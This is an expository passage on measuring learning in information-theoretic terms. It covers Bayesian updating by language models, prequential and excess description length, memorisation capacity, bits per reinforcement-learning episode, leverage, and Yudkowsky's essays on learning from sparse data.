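The researchers then trained three of the smaller models further, either on the correct recommendations or on the Bayesian program's guesses, which were often wrong in the early rounds.

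| Accuracy after five rounds | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on the Bayesian program's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers. A correct answer in round one depends on information nobody could have had yet, whereas the program's guess reflects the evidence so far. The skill also carried over to other tasks. On web shopping, which wasn't in the training, Gemma's accuracy rose from 54 per cent to 73 per cent after training on the guesses and to 61 per cent after training on correct answers.

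Accuracy is a coarse measure of updating, because many different beliefs lead to the same recommendation. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) trained simple decoders on the internal activity of Gemma models to read their beliefs about the user's preferences, and compared these with the Bayesian program's probabilities. After the fourth round, the KL divergence between the two was 38 per cent lower for the model trained on Bayesian guesses than for the one trained on correct answers. Its mistakes were also more reasonable. When it chose wrongly, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52 per cent and the last choice 17 per cent, compared with 48 and 26 per cent for the other model.

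OpenAI's models have quickly improved at a version of the bag task. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) gave them the same problems as four earlier experiments, in which people judged which of two bingo cages some balls came from. They scored the answers by efficiency, the chance of picking the right cage divided by a Bayesian's chance. People scored above 96 per cent. GPT-3.5 was 12 to 22 per cent less efficient than people and often ignored the prior. GPT-4 was about as good as people, GPT-4o was slightly better, and o1 scored close to 100 per cent.

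People can be conservative and still have high efficiency. Someone who says 0.75 instead of 0.97 still picks the right bag, so the low estimate doesn't lower their efficiency.

Newer models solve such simple problems perfectly if they reason before answering. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models a table of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. With at most one feature to consider, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no consequential errors in their beliefs or decisions at medium or high reasoning effort. With five features, they made errors in their beliefs.

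Some of those errors may come from a different reading of the problem. The researchers generated the outcomes from the number of features present but didn't tell the models this. When they recalculated the correct answers from the particular features present, the losses shrank. The weight of evidence depends on assumptions about how the data arose, so a ratio far from 1 can reflect different assumptions rather than bad arithmetic.

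### Overreaction and entrenchment in language models

Language models make larger errors when they update on conversation than on tables of data. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model answered a question and then received advice from another source. Its confidence changed 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule warranted when the advice opposed its answer, but only 1.095 times as much when the advice agreed. People in the bag task, by contrast, change their confidence too little. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) similarly found that people often kept their initial opinion after reading comments on a topic, while models that were supposed to imitate them changed it more often.

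In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), every model also overreacted to incoming laboratory results on every dataset, and beliefs moved most after the first result. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that updates became smaller and less consistent with Bayes' rule over a long strategic game, which could lead to underreaction later. The direction of the error evidently depends on the situation, as it does for people.

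The strategic-play study used the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between a model's updates and the ones Bayes' rule prescribes. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure and found that larger and more capable models update more coherently. But a correlation isn't affected by scale, so a model that always moved 32 per cent of the warranted distance would have a perfect coefficient of 1. The coefficient therefore can't replace the ratio.

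For questions without a known answer, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used a test closely related to the movement test. A Bayesian's current belief should not predict how that belief will change next, so they measured how well language models' current beliefs predicted their next changes. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. The models reasoned in writing about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper, and a second model judged how confident the text was at each stage.

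The score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with ordinary written reasoning. On forecasting questions whose outcomes were later known, higher scores were associated with worse forecasts. Random error in reading the initial belief would push the score below zero, so it can't explain the positive scores. They could arise if the judge reads more conviction into a finished argument than into its opening, although the judge's ratings correlated well with those of two human evaluators (0.88 and 0.72).

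Augenblick and Rabin's forecasters had the opposite problem, because their beliefs moved too much. They were reacting to years of news, whereas these models received no new evidence and were responding only to their own reasoning.

### Measuring the beliefs themselves

These scores all assume that the stated probability is the one the learner uses. Qiu and colleagues asked their models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculated recommendations from the ratings. The calculated recommendations were generally more accurate than the models' own, so the models had learned more than they acted on. Tsvilodub and colleagues found the same gap inside the model trained on correct answers. In the biochemical study, by contrast, stated beliefs and choices agreed well, and both shifted more than the evidence justified.

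Sun and colleagues separate the loss caused by a wrong belief from the loss caused by failing to act on a belief. Suppose an unnecessary repair costs £1 and a missed fault costs £4, so a repair is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 1/5. If the true probability is 0.3, ordering no repair has an expected cost of 4 × 0.3 = £1.20, which is £0.50 more than the expected cost of ordering one. A model that orders no repair loses that £0.50 through a wrong belief if it estimated the probability at 0.1, and through failing to act on its belief if it estimated 0.3. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly made the second kind of error. Even when the researchers gave it the probability, it chose the matching action only 87 to 90 per cent of the time. Training a model to state more accurate beliefs did not necessarily improve its decisions, so a tester needs to measure both.

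Answers near 0 or 1 cause the most trouble, because log-odds stretch the ends of the scale. In the bag task, an answer of 0.95 gives a ratio of 87 per cent, 0.97 gives 103 per cent and 0.99 gives 136 per cent. An answer of 1 gives an infinite ratio, which makes the group's average infinite too. Analysts often replace 1 with 0.99 or 0.999, but the first gives a ratio of 136 per cent and the second 204 per cent.

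Language models often give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) calculated likelihood ratios from the probabilities that models stated, and 99.0 per cent of GPT-4o's and 95.6 per cent of Claude's were infinite. The study rated both models as accurate at updating, but an infinite likelihood ratio makes the correct posterior 1 for almost any prior, so the models had little opportunity to be wrong. A tester can avoid this problem by using evidence of 1 to 3 bits, taking medians instead of averages, and reporting how many answers were exactly 0 or 1.

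When evidence is very weak, the problem is rounding. If the correct answer is 50.5 per cent and people answer in whole percentages, 50 gives a ratio of 0 and 51 gives a ratio of 2, so nobody can get the correct ratio of 1. The movement test is less sensitive to rounding. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of the squared version, rounding to the nearest 5 per cent usually changed the result by 5 per cent or less, though not always in the same direction. But the version in bits becomes infinite if someone rounds to 0 and later changes their mind.

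Finally, the wording of a problem and the order of the evidence can change the answer. Mu and colleagues used bingo cages partly because verbal stories, such as descriptions of people who might be engineers or lawyers, bring in information that the experimenter can't control. In He and colleagues' study, an instruction to think critically cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on forecasting questions from 0.076 to 0.007, but its score on contested opinions stayed at 0.12. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models in simulated trials became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the prompt told them to use Bayes' rule. Presenting the same evidence in several wordings and orders gives a range of ratios. If two learners differ by less than this range, the difference may come from the test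 itself.

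## Measuring what a trained model has absorbed

A language model can state a probability when asked, but training changes a neural network's answers to countless questions at once. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts, also called parameters) don't contain a readable list of hypotheses and their probabilities, so nobody can calculate the entropy of its beliefs before and after training. Researchers instead measure its learning through its predictions, since the network gives a probability for every possible label, meaning the answer to a given input.

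### Why log loss is a code length

Networks that predict labels are usually trained to minimize log loss, the surprisal of the correct label. Software often reports this loss in nats, which use natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts nats to bits.

The code for the mechanic's four causes was 0, 10, 110 and 111, and its lengths match the surprisals of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver always knows where each one ends. Every code with this property satisfies Kraft's inequality, which requires the sum of 2^−length over all codewords to be at most 1. Here the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Just as probabilities can't total more than 1, this limits how many codewords can be short, and shortening one eventually means lengthening another. Conversely, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, any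 probability distribution Q defines a code in which the outcome x takes −log2 Q(x) digits, to within one digit.

Arithmetic coding encodes the entire sequence of labels as a single number, which avoids rounding each label's code length to a whole number of binary digits. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) calls the additional overhead small. A network's total log loss on 1,000 labels is therefore almost exactly the number of binary digits a sender would need to transmit them to someone with the same network.

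### Sending labels to a learner

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) describe a sender, Alice, who has a set of inputs and their labels, and a receiver, Bob, who has only the inputs. They have identical copies of a network and agree on exactly how to train it. Alice encodes the first label using the network's current probabilities. Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical. They repeat this for each label. At the end Bob has all the labels and the trained network, although Alice never sent him any weights.

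The length of Alice's whole message is the prequential code length:

prequential code length = Σ −log2 P(label i | input i, network trained on labels 1 to i − 1)

"Prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential". Each label counts only the first time Bob sees it, because he can train on it again without Alice resending it. Retraining a large network after every label would be too slow, so researchers usually retrain it after each block of labels.

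Suppose Alice sends 1,000 binary labels in four blocks of 250. After training on all of them, the network has a loss of 0.25 bits per label on new examples. The best achievable loss is 0.2 bits, because some of the labels are noise.

| Labels | Loss before training on them (bits per label) | Code length (bits) | Bits above a loss of 0.25 | Bits above a loss of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | 1.0 | 250 | 187.5 | 200 |
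| 251–500 | 0.6 | 150 | 87.5 | 100 |
| 501–750 | 0.4 | 100 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 751–1,000 | 0.3 | 75 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Total | | 575 | 325 | 375 |

The prequential code length is 575 bits. It includes everything Alice had to send, including noise that no network could have predicted, so it keeps growing with the number of labels even after learning has stopped. Isolating the learning requires subtracting the number of bits the labels would have taken without it.

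Donoway and colleagues subtract what the finished network would need for as many new examples:

excess description length = prequential code length − n × final test loss

In this example, the difference is 575 − 1,000 × 0.25 = 325 bits. On a graph of loss against the number of labels, it is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, had earlier subtracted the best achievable loss, which gives the surplus description length. Over these 1,000 labels it is 575 − 200 = 375 bits. Their definition continues the sum over an endless stream of labels:

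surplus description length = Σ (expected loss on label i − best achievable loss), for i = 1, 2, 3, …

The 375 bits are therefore only a lower bound, because the network is still 0.05 bits per label above the best achievable loss.

The best achievable loss is rarely known, so Whitney and colleagues let the user choose a tolerance and count only the loss above it. With a tolerance of 0.3 bits, the first three blocks contribute 175, 75 and 25 bits, and later labels add nothing as long as the loss stays at or below 0.3. The surplus is then 275 bits, which is the total excess loss the model accumulates while learning to predict with a loss of 0.3.

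The surplus was meant to be a measure that doesn't depend on how much data the tester has. One experiment compared three ways of preparing images of handwritten digits for a small classifier. With 60 labelled images, features from a network trained to compress and reconstruct such images gave the shortest prequential code. With about 32,000, features from a network trained on photographs of objects gave a code less than half as long. At a tolerance of 0.14 bits, the surplus was 376 bits for the photograph features and 2,650 for raw pixels. For the reconstruction features, the method gave only a lower bound, because the classifier had not reached the tolerance.

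### What a high excess means

A slower learner might have losses of 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 bits on the four blocks and finish with the same test loss of 0.25. Its prequential code length is 750 bits and its excess is 500. It needed 175 more bits from Alice than the faster learner did to reach the same test loss. A network that predicted the labels with a loss of 0.25 from the start would have an excess of 0. So a high excess shows that a learner had to take in a lot of information to reach its final performance, and doesn't mean that it is a better learner.

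Donoway and colleagues describe the excess as information absorbed into the network's parameters, which is too literal. The slow and fast learners could end up with the same weights, and then the additional 175 bits can't be stored in them. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, can raise the excess by itself. Donoway and colleagues accept that the number depends on the training procedure and recommend keeping the procedure fixed when comparing tasks or models.

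An ideal Bayesian learner has no such inefficiency. For the coin with an unknown bias, the expected surplus over 100 tosses is 2.74 bits, which equals the expected information gain about the bias. The expected excess is about 2 bits, because the learner's forecasts after 100 tosses are still slightly worse than those of someone who knows the bias.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the area between the loss curve and the final loss to estimate how complex the learned model is, so a simple model is one that needs few examples. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use the same area to estimate roughly how much structure a learner with limited computing power can learn from a dataset. For a more rigorous estimate, they add up the KL divergences between a teacher model and a student model during training.

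Yang and colleagues subtract the final network's total loss on the training labels themselves, which gives the prequential regret. Suppose the network in the example has partly memorised its 1,000 training labels and has an average loss of 0.05 bits per label on them. The regret is then 575 − 50 = 525 bits. This is 200 bits more than the excess, because the average loss is 0.2 bits per label lower on the training labels than on the test labels.

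The average regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, provided the network gives its training labels at least as much probability as someone could assign them by inference from the weights. The description length is measured against the weights the same procedure would produce from the same inputs with other plausible labels. The condition fails for networks that fit their data poorly, and for those that memorise so completely that the weights reveal the labels. Nobody can check this condition directly for a real network.

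In 540 networks trained to classify small photographs, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between test loss and training loss. Part of that correlation is built in, because the regret always equals the excess plus the number of labels times the gap. The correlation is still useful because an experimenter can calculate the regret without test data.

### Random labels, rare cases and formats

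Donoway and colleagues use simple cases to show what the excess leaves out. If every label is a fair coin toss, no network can predict a label better than chance before seeing it, so 1,000 labels take at least 1,000 bits to encode on average. New labels also take at least 1 bit each on average, so the excess of a sensible learner is 0, even if it trains on the data for weeks.

A network that memorises random labels can have a negative excess. Suppose it stays close to even odds the first time it sees each label, but after many passes over the data it becomes overconfident and gives 90 per cent probability to one answer on every new input. It is wrong half the time, so its test loss is 1/2 × 0.152 + 1/2 × 3.322 = 1.737 bits per label. Over 1,000 labels, its excess is 1,000 − 1,737 = −737 bits. The proof that the excess is never negative on average assumes that training never makes predictions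 on new data worse on average, but here it does.

A rule that applies to few inputs adds little to the excess. If a rule saves 1 bit per label on 1 per cent of inputs, learning it improves the average loss by 0.01 bits. About ten of 1,000 training examples would involve the rule, and if the network learns it after five of them, the rule contributes 5 bits to the excess. The excess can therefore be low even when the network has changed a lot on a rare kind of input. Measuring that kind separately, with training and test examples that both come from it, would detect the change. Training only on the rare inputs and testing on all inputs would give a meaningless result, because the formula assumes that both sets come from the same source.

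Format can distort the result in the other direction. Suppose a network must write "The answer is" before each answer, and it makes no progress on the answers. The phrase adds 3 excess bits on each of the first ten examples and none afterwards. After 100 examples the excess is 30 bits, or 0.3 per example, and after 500 it is 0.06 per example. Someone looking only at these numbers would see learning that slows down, although the network hasn't begun to learn the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer.

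### Elicited and newly taught abilities

The excess was designed to distinguish two possible effects of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a particular task. Fine-tuning may elicit an ability that the model already had but didn't show, or it may teach a new one. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases because it can rise from the same low level to the same high level in both. The difference matters for safety because people with little data and computing power could elicit an ability that the model already has.

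Donoway and colleagues predict that the excess per example falls as the training set grows when an ability is elicited, but rises at first when it is taught. Their model of teaching is a task made up of K separate concepts. The network has to see each concept once, and doing so saves Δ bits on every later example of it. After n examples the expected excess is approximately

K × Δ × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

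With 100 concepts worth 1 bit each, this gives the following values.

| Training examples | Total excess (bits) | Excess per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 179 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |

After 20 examples, the network has used nearly a full bit to encode each label, but 82 per cent of the concepts have not yet appeared, so new labels would take almost as many bits each. The excess per example peaks when the number of examples, n, is about 1.79 times the number of concepts, K. After that, most examples repeat known concepts.

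A preview of experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models reports both patterns. When the researchers first taught a model the underlying skill, such as multiplication in another notation, the later task changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern.

The pattern is weaker evidence about hidden abilities than it may seem. By the same formula, the curve for a task with only two new concepts would peak after about four examples. An experimenter whose smallest training set has 50 examples would see only the decline and might conclude that the model already had the ability. The curve shows how much the model had to learn, which can be a small amount even when the ability is new.

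### Can one binary label supply many bits?

The average information a label provides about the underlying rule is the mutual information between the label and the hypothesis. It can't exceed the label's entropy, so it is at most 1 bit for a binary label. To explain how a few examples can unlock an ability, Donoway and colleagues argue that one binary label can provide far more than 1 bit. This is true of a single lucky result, like the "yes" that removed 10 bits of uncertainty about 1,024 hypotheses. But they also write that the mutual information can be as large as log m, for m hypotheses, even when the label's entropy is small, which is false.

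Their "hypothesis collapse" proposition has a related problem. It considers m equally likely hypotheses and k possible labels, and makes two assumptions:

- exactly one hypothesis predicts the label that the learner observes;
- every possible label is predicted by exactly m/k hypotheses.

It concludes that the example adds log2 k bits to the excess while removing log2 m bits of uncertainty about the hypothesis. But the assumptions can hold together only if m = k, so there must be as many labels as hypotheses. The two quantities are then equal, and the label never provides more bits of information than are needed to send it. A binary label allows just two hypotheses, and both quantities are 1 bit. Eight hypotheses require eight labels, and both quantities are 3 bits.

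Dropping the second assumption doesn't change this. Suppose one of eight hypotheses predicts "yes" and the other seven predict "no". A "yes" removes 3 bits of uncertainty, but the learner gave it a probability of 1/8, so Alice also needs 3 bits to send it. (The paper says that a binary label can add at most 1 bit to the excess in this situation, but here it adds 3.)

A better explanation of elicitation is that a model can use the same bit many times. Suppose a model gives equal probability to answering in English and in French, and the label on one example provides the 1 bit needed to choose between them. If the model then answers 1,000 questions in separate conversations, it saves 1 bit on each, or 1,000 bits in total.

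### How much a network can memorise

Because memorised noise adds nothing to the excess, memorisation needs a separate measure. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log2 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. There is no pattern to learn, so if a trained model can encode its training sequences in fewer bits, it must have stored the difference:

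memorised bits = 704 × number of sequences − total log loss of the trained model on them

They repeated this with more and more sequences until the total stopped growing, and took the maximum as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 27.1 million bits, equivalent to about 38,500 complete sequences. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 binary digits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 bits to 3.83, so most of the added digits stored nothing useful. These values are lower bounds, since a model trained with a better method might store more.

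Capacity can differ from 3.6 bits per parameter, depending on the model and how it is trained. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model and trained while the original weights stay fixed. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 when the whole model was trained. Two adapters of nearly equal size stored 3.06 and 2.03 bits per parameter depending on which parts of the network they modified. Measurements after 16,000 training steps were 14 to 34 per cent lower than after 256,000.

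Donoway and colleagues report that adapters begin to perform worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of excess per parameter for elicited abilities, and above 1 bit for taught ones. If adapters can store at least 2 bits per parameter, those that were already doing worse at 0.1 bits had probably not run out of space. Donoway and colleagues leave open what causes the thresholds.

Capacity is the amount of noise a network could store. To measure how much a model has actually stored from ordinary text, Morris and colleagues compared the text's code length under that model with its code length under a reference model trained on far more data, and counted only the additional saving as memorisation. They found that models began to predict new text better once the training set exceeded the models' capacity. One theory they offer is that a model without room to store every item separately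 has to share information between items.

### Bits saved in an artificial language

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) separates the two kinds of learning using an artificial language with known rules. The language has 60 words, divided into six categories of ten. Every sentence has one word from each of the categories A, B, C, D and E in that order, with a word from category U at the beginning or end. A model that gives all 60 words equal probability at every position needs 6 × log2 60 = 35.44 bits per sentence. There are 2 × 10^6 grammatical sentences, so a model that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorized none of its training sentences needs log2 (2 × 10^6) = 20.93 bits. Learning the grammar can therefore save 14.51 bits per sentence.

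Any larger saving on the training sentences has to come from memorisation. For example, if a tenth of all grammatical sentences were in the training set, a model that had memorised which ones could save another log2 10 = 3.32 bits on each. It would then do badly on the other sentences, because it would give them almost no probability.

Wang and colleagues trained three models of different sizes. In all three, the savings on familiar and unfamiliar sentences first grew together towards 14.51 bits. The smallest model stayed close to that value. The two larger ones exceeded it on familiar sentences while getting worse on unfamiliar ones, and this effect was strongest in the largest model.

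They present this as evidence against the view that models memorise until they are full and only then generalise. But Morris and colleagues compared finished models trained on different amounts of data, while Wang and colleagues followed each model through a long training run on a fixed amount. Both sets of results are consistent with a model learning general rules early, then memorising if it has room and enough training time.

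### Bits per episode in reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on correct answers and can learn from every word of them. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answer and receives a reward. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025 that the reward provides only a few bits per attempt. If the reward only marks the answer right or wrong, it provides at most 1 bit per attempt on average, and at most 0.08 bits for a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts.

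Schulman's group used this argument to explain why a small adapter has enough capacity for reinforcement learning. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, a model attempted each of 2,000 problems eight times in each of three passes, so the rewards provided at most 48,000 bits. Its adapter had 2.2 million parameters, which could hold about 4.4 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to the same question against each other. On three-digit addition, both methods raised accuracy from 77 per cent to about 95. To estimate how many bits each adapter had learned that were specific to its training problems, they measured how many more bits it saved on those answers than on unseen ones, then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other problems. The result was about 193 bits for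 supervised training and 57 for GRPO. The ratio of roughly three to one is imprecise, because the subtracted amount varied by tens of bits between runs.

The methods differed much more on secrets planted in the training data. Supervised training stored 92 per cent of the information in random two-digit codes and 60 per cent in eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none in either case. Under GRPO, the model never produced the right eight-digit code, so it was never rewarded for one.

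The limit of 1 bit per attempt doesn't explain the failure on two-digit codes. During GRPO training, the model made 1,536 attempts at each of the most frequent codes, and a learner who eliminated wrong guesses would need at most 100. The limit caps how much a model could learn from the rewards, but how much it does learn also depends on the training method and on which answers it tries. On addition, the model often produced the right answer by itself, so GRPO could reinforce it.

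### Code length that falls without training

The number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text can also fall while its weights stay fixed. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a network with 300 million parameters only on sequences from randomly generated programs, with no real language. They then gave it Wikipedia text in six languages, one byte at a time. A byte has eight binary digits, so encoding it with a uniform guess takes 8 bits. After a million bytes, the model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language.

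Because the network predicts each byte before seeing it, the bits used for each byte add up to a prequential code length. The network's weights stay fixed, so it learns only by reading the text. The final values can't be used to rank the languages by difficulty, because a byte holds a different amount of text in each. The standard encoding uses one byte for most English letters and three for a Chinese character. The network also compressed source code to 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 2.40 for the common compression program gzip. The network's figure doesn't include the size of the network itself, which the receiver would need to have already.

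The bits a trained model still needs per symbol may reflect the learner's limits instead of true randomness. The researchers also showed the network a sequence marking which numbers are prime, and after a million symbols it needed 0.28 bits per symbol. Predictions based only on how common primes are would have needed 0.37. On the digits of π, the network still needed 1.00 bit per binary symbol, although a short program can calculate them all. Finzi and colleagues define information relative to the observer, since a sequence that looks random to one learner may be fully predictable to another with more computing power.

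*Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) took a different approach, estimating the mutual information between a language model's internal activity and the text before and after each point. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2, information about the text to come increased early in training. Later, the model discarded information about the text it had already read, keeping mainly what helped with prediction. These estimates describe what the model's activity represents while it reads, not how much its weights have stored. The paper also rescales the entropies to lie between 0 and 1, so its results can't be compared directly with code lengths in bits.

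## Comparing learners with each other and with an ideal reasoner

Two learners can gain the same number of bits without learning equally well. To compare them fairly, an evaluator has to give them the same question and the same evidence, find out what each believed beforehand, and state which ratio the comparison uses.

Suppose Ann and Ben read the same manual, which answers 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions about a machine. Ann already knows 80 of the answers and has no idea about the rest, so she can gain 20 bits. Ben knows 20 and has no idea about the rest, so he can gain 80. Afterwards Ann knows 95 answers and Ben knows 60. Ben has gained more bits, 40 to Ann's 15, but Ann has gained a larger share of the bits available to her, 75 per cent to Ben's 50. If Ann read for ten hours and Ben for five, Ben learned faster, at 8 bits an hour to Ann's 1.5.

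The share of available bits a learner gains is usually the best measure of how well they learn, though here it is fair only if the answers Ann was missing were no harder than the ones Ben was missing. When the evidence is noisy, nobody could remove all the uncertainty, so the available bits are those an exact Bayesian with the same prior would expect to gain from it.

A language model's starting point is hard to establish because its training text may have contained the answers. A low excess description length can mean either that the model learns quickly or that it already knew most of the task. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) adds that the amount a learner acquires depends on its computing budget and built-in assumptions, so a comparison should report those too.

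A ratio also shows how much more data the less efficient learner needs. A learner who rules out half of the remaining possibilities with each observation gains 1 bit each time and finds the right one among a billion after about 30 observations. A learner who rules out only a quarter gains 0.415 bits each time and needs about 72. The second learner needs 2.4 times as much data, however many possibilities there are at the start.

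### Leverage

Chernowitz proposes a ratio called leverage for learners who can work out answers they have never seen. Leverage is the predictive uncertainty that an answer removes, divided by the surprisal of that answer. Predictive uncertainty is the sum of the entropies of the learner's separate forecasts for all the answers.

In the simplest example, a hidden map turns one binary digit into another. There are four such maps: always give 0, always give 1, repeat the input, or reverse it. One learner has no idea which of the four is the hidden map. Another knows that the map either repeats the input or reverses it. Both learners ask what the map gives for input 0, and the answer is 1.

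| | No idea | Knows the map isn't constant |
|---|---|---|
| Maps still possible at the start | 4 | 2 |
| Uncertainty about which map it is (bits) | 2 | 1 |
| Predictive uncertainty over both inputs (bits) | 2 | 2 |
| Surprisal of the answer (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Predictive uncertainty cleared (bits) | 1 | 2 |
| Leverage | 1 | 2 |

At the start, the second learner is no better at predicting either answer. But once it sees that input 0 gives 1, it knows the map must be the one that reverses its input, so it also knows that input 1 gives 0.

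On average, a yes-or-no answer can provide at most 1 bit about any one stated question. The second learner stays within that limit even though it clears 2 bits. It gains 1 bit about which map is the right one, 1 bit about the result for input 0 and 1 bit about the result for input 1. Leverage is the sum of the last two gains, although they are the same bit of information used twice. Total correlation is Chernowitz's term for the predictive uncertainty minus the uncertainty about the map. It is 1 bit for this learner and 0 for the one with no idea.

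Partial knowledge gives a value in between. A learner who is 90 per cent sure that the map isn't constant clears 1.53 bits with the first answer. In a larger world, one answer can clear far more. If only two equally likely maps remain and they disagree about 1,000 inputs, an answer about any of those inputs clears 1,000 bits.

A single run can have high leverage by luck. In an example with 16 possible maps, the predictive uncertainty starts at 2.925 bits and the learner clears all of it with 2.231 bits of surprisal, a leverage of 1.31. But the learner had given the true map a fairly high probability, 21 per cent. Averaged over all the maps, the surprisal would be 2.71 bits and the leverage only 1.08. Chernowitz divides the average uncertainty cleared by the average surprisal, because an average of the individual ratios could depend mostly on a few lucky runs with almost no surprisal.

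Leverage has two weaknesses as a way to compare learners. First, it depends on which questions the evaluator lists. If the evaluator includes the question about input 1 ten times in different words, the second learner's leverage rises from 2 to 11. Second, it assumes that the learner's prior is right. Suppose the map always gives 1, but the learner is sure that it isn't constant. When the learner sees that input 0 gives 1, it becomes certain, wrongly, that input 1 gives 0, but its leverage is still 2. Scoring each forecast by its gain towards the truth would reveal the mistake.

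### Einstein and the three frames

Yudkowsky's essay *Einstein's Speed* (2008) describes something like leverage in physics. Einstein had very little experimental evidence about how gravity differs from Newton's account. The main exception was a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, which Yudkowsky believes Einstein used only to check the finished theory. Einstein started from the idea that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell whether the room is accelerating or the rest of the universe is accelerating the other way.

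Yudkowsky argues that Einstein was still learning from data when he developed general relativity. The known laws of physics share features, which Yudkowsky calls the "character" of physical law, and Einstein used them to predict what the next law would look like. Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where physicists kept adding correction factors to Newton's theory, and unified them only after atomic clocks on aeroplanes had shown that gravity affects time. Those physicists would insist that nobody could have found the theory with less evidence.

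He also warns against copying Einstein, since history hides those who reasoned from scanty evidence and failed.

*That Alien Message*, the next essay in the series, is a story about the limits of learning from data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and the changes spell out a binary message. The message lasts about seven weeks and encodes a picture in 4,194,304 digits. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the third picture, the humans have worked out much of the physics of the world that sent them. They guard against overfitting by showing students only the first 32 rows of a picture and testing whether the students' theories predict the other 224.

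For the senders, these decades pass in moments. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence could learn from us in the same way. He claims that one watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics".

The essay combines this claim with a provable limit. On average, one more binary digit eliminates at most half of the remaining probability. If "yes" has probability q and the evidence is free of error, the average share eliminated is 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1/2. Redundancy lowers the limit. In the story, the first two groups of 32 digits differ in only 7 places. If every group differed from the one before at that rate, with each digit changing independently, the whole picture would contain at most 3.2 million bits of information.

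Yudkowsky is right that this limit is far above what people achieve. Three frames from a basic webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 binary digits per pixel, contain about 22 million digits. A physical theory that took 10,000 bits to write down would fit into them more than 2,000 times. But the limit is only the most that the frames could teach, and it gives no reason to think that these particular frames teach anything about general relativity.

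### What a falling apple can reveal

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, wrote a detailed reply. The first few frames might reveal that objects exist, that space has three dimensions and that the apple accelerates. After that, each frame is largely predictable from the ones before. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on collects a lot of data and almost no information.

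Under Newton's law, masses attract each other, but two falling apples don't visibly move together. For apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, the attraction is about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons. Even without air, it would move each apple only about a nanometre in ten seconds. titotal's figure for this distance is a tenth of that, because the essay treats the force as the acceleration. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

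Other explanations also fit the frames. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Both are simpler than an attraction to a huge mass that never appears in the picture. titotal illustrates this problem using computer-generated pictures of an apple and some grass, made by software that contains neither theory of gravity.

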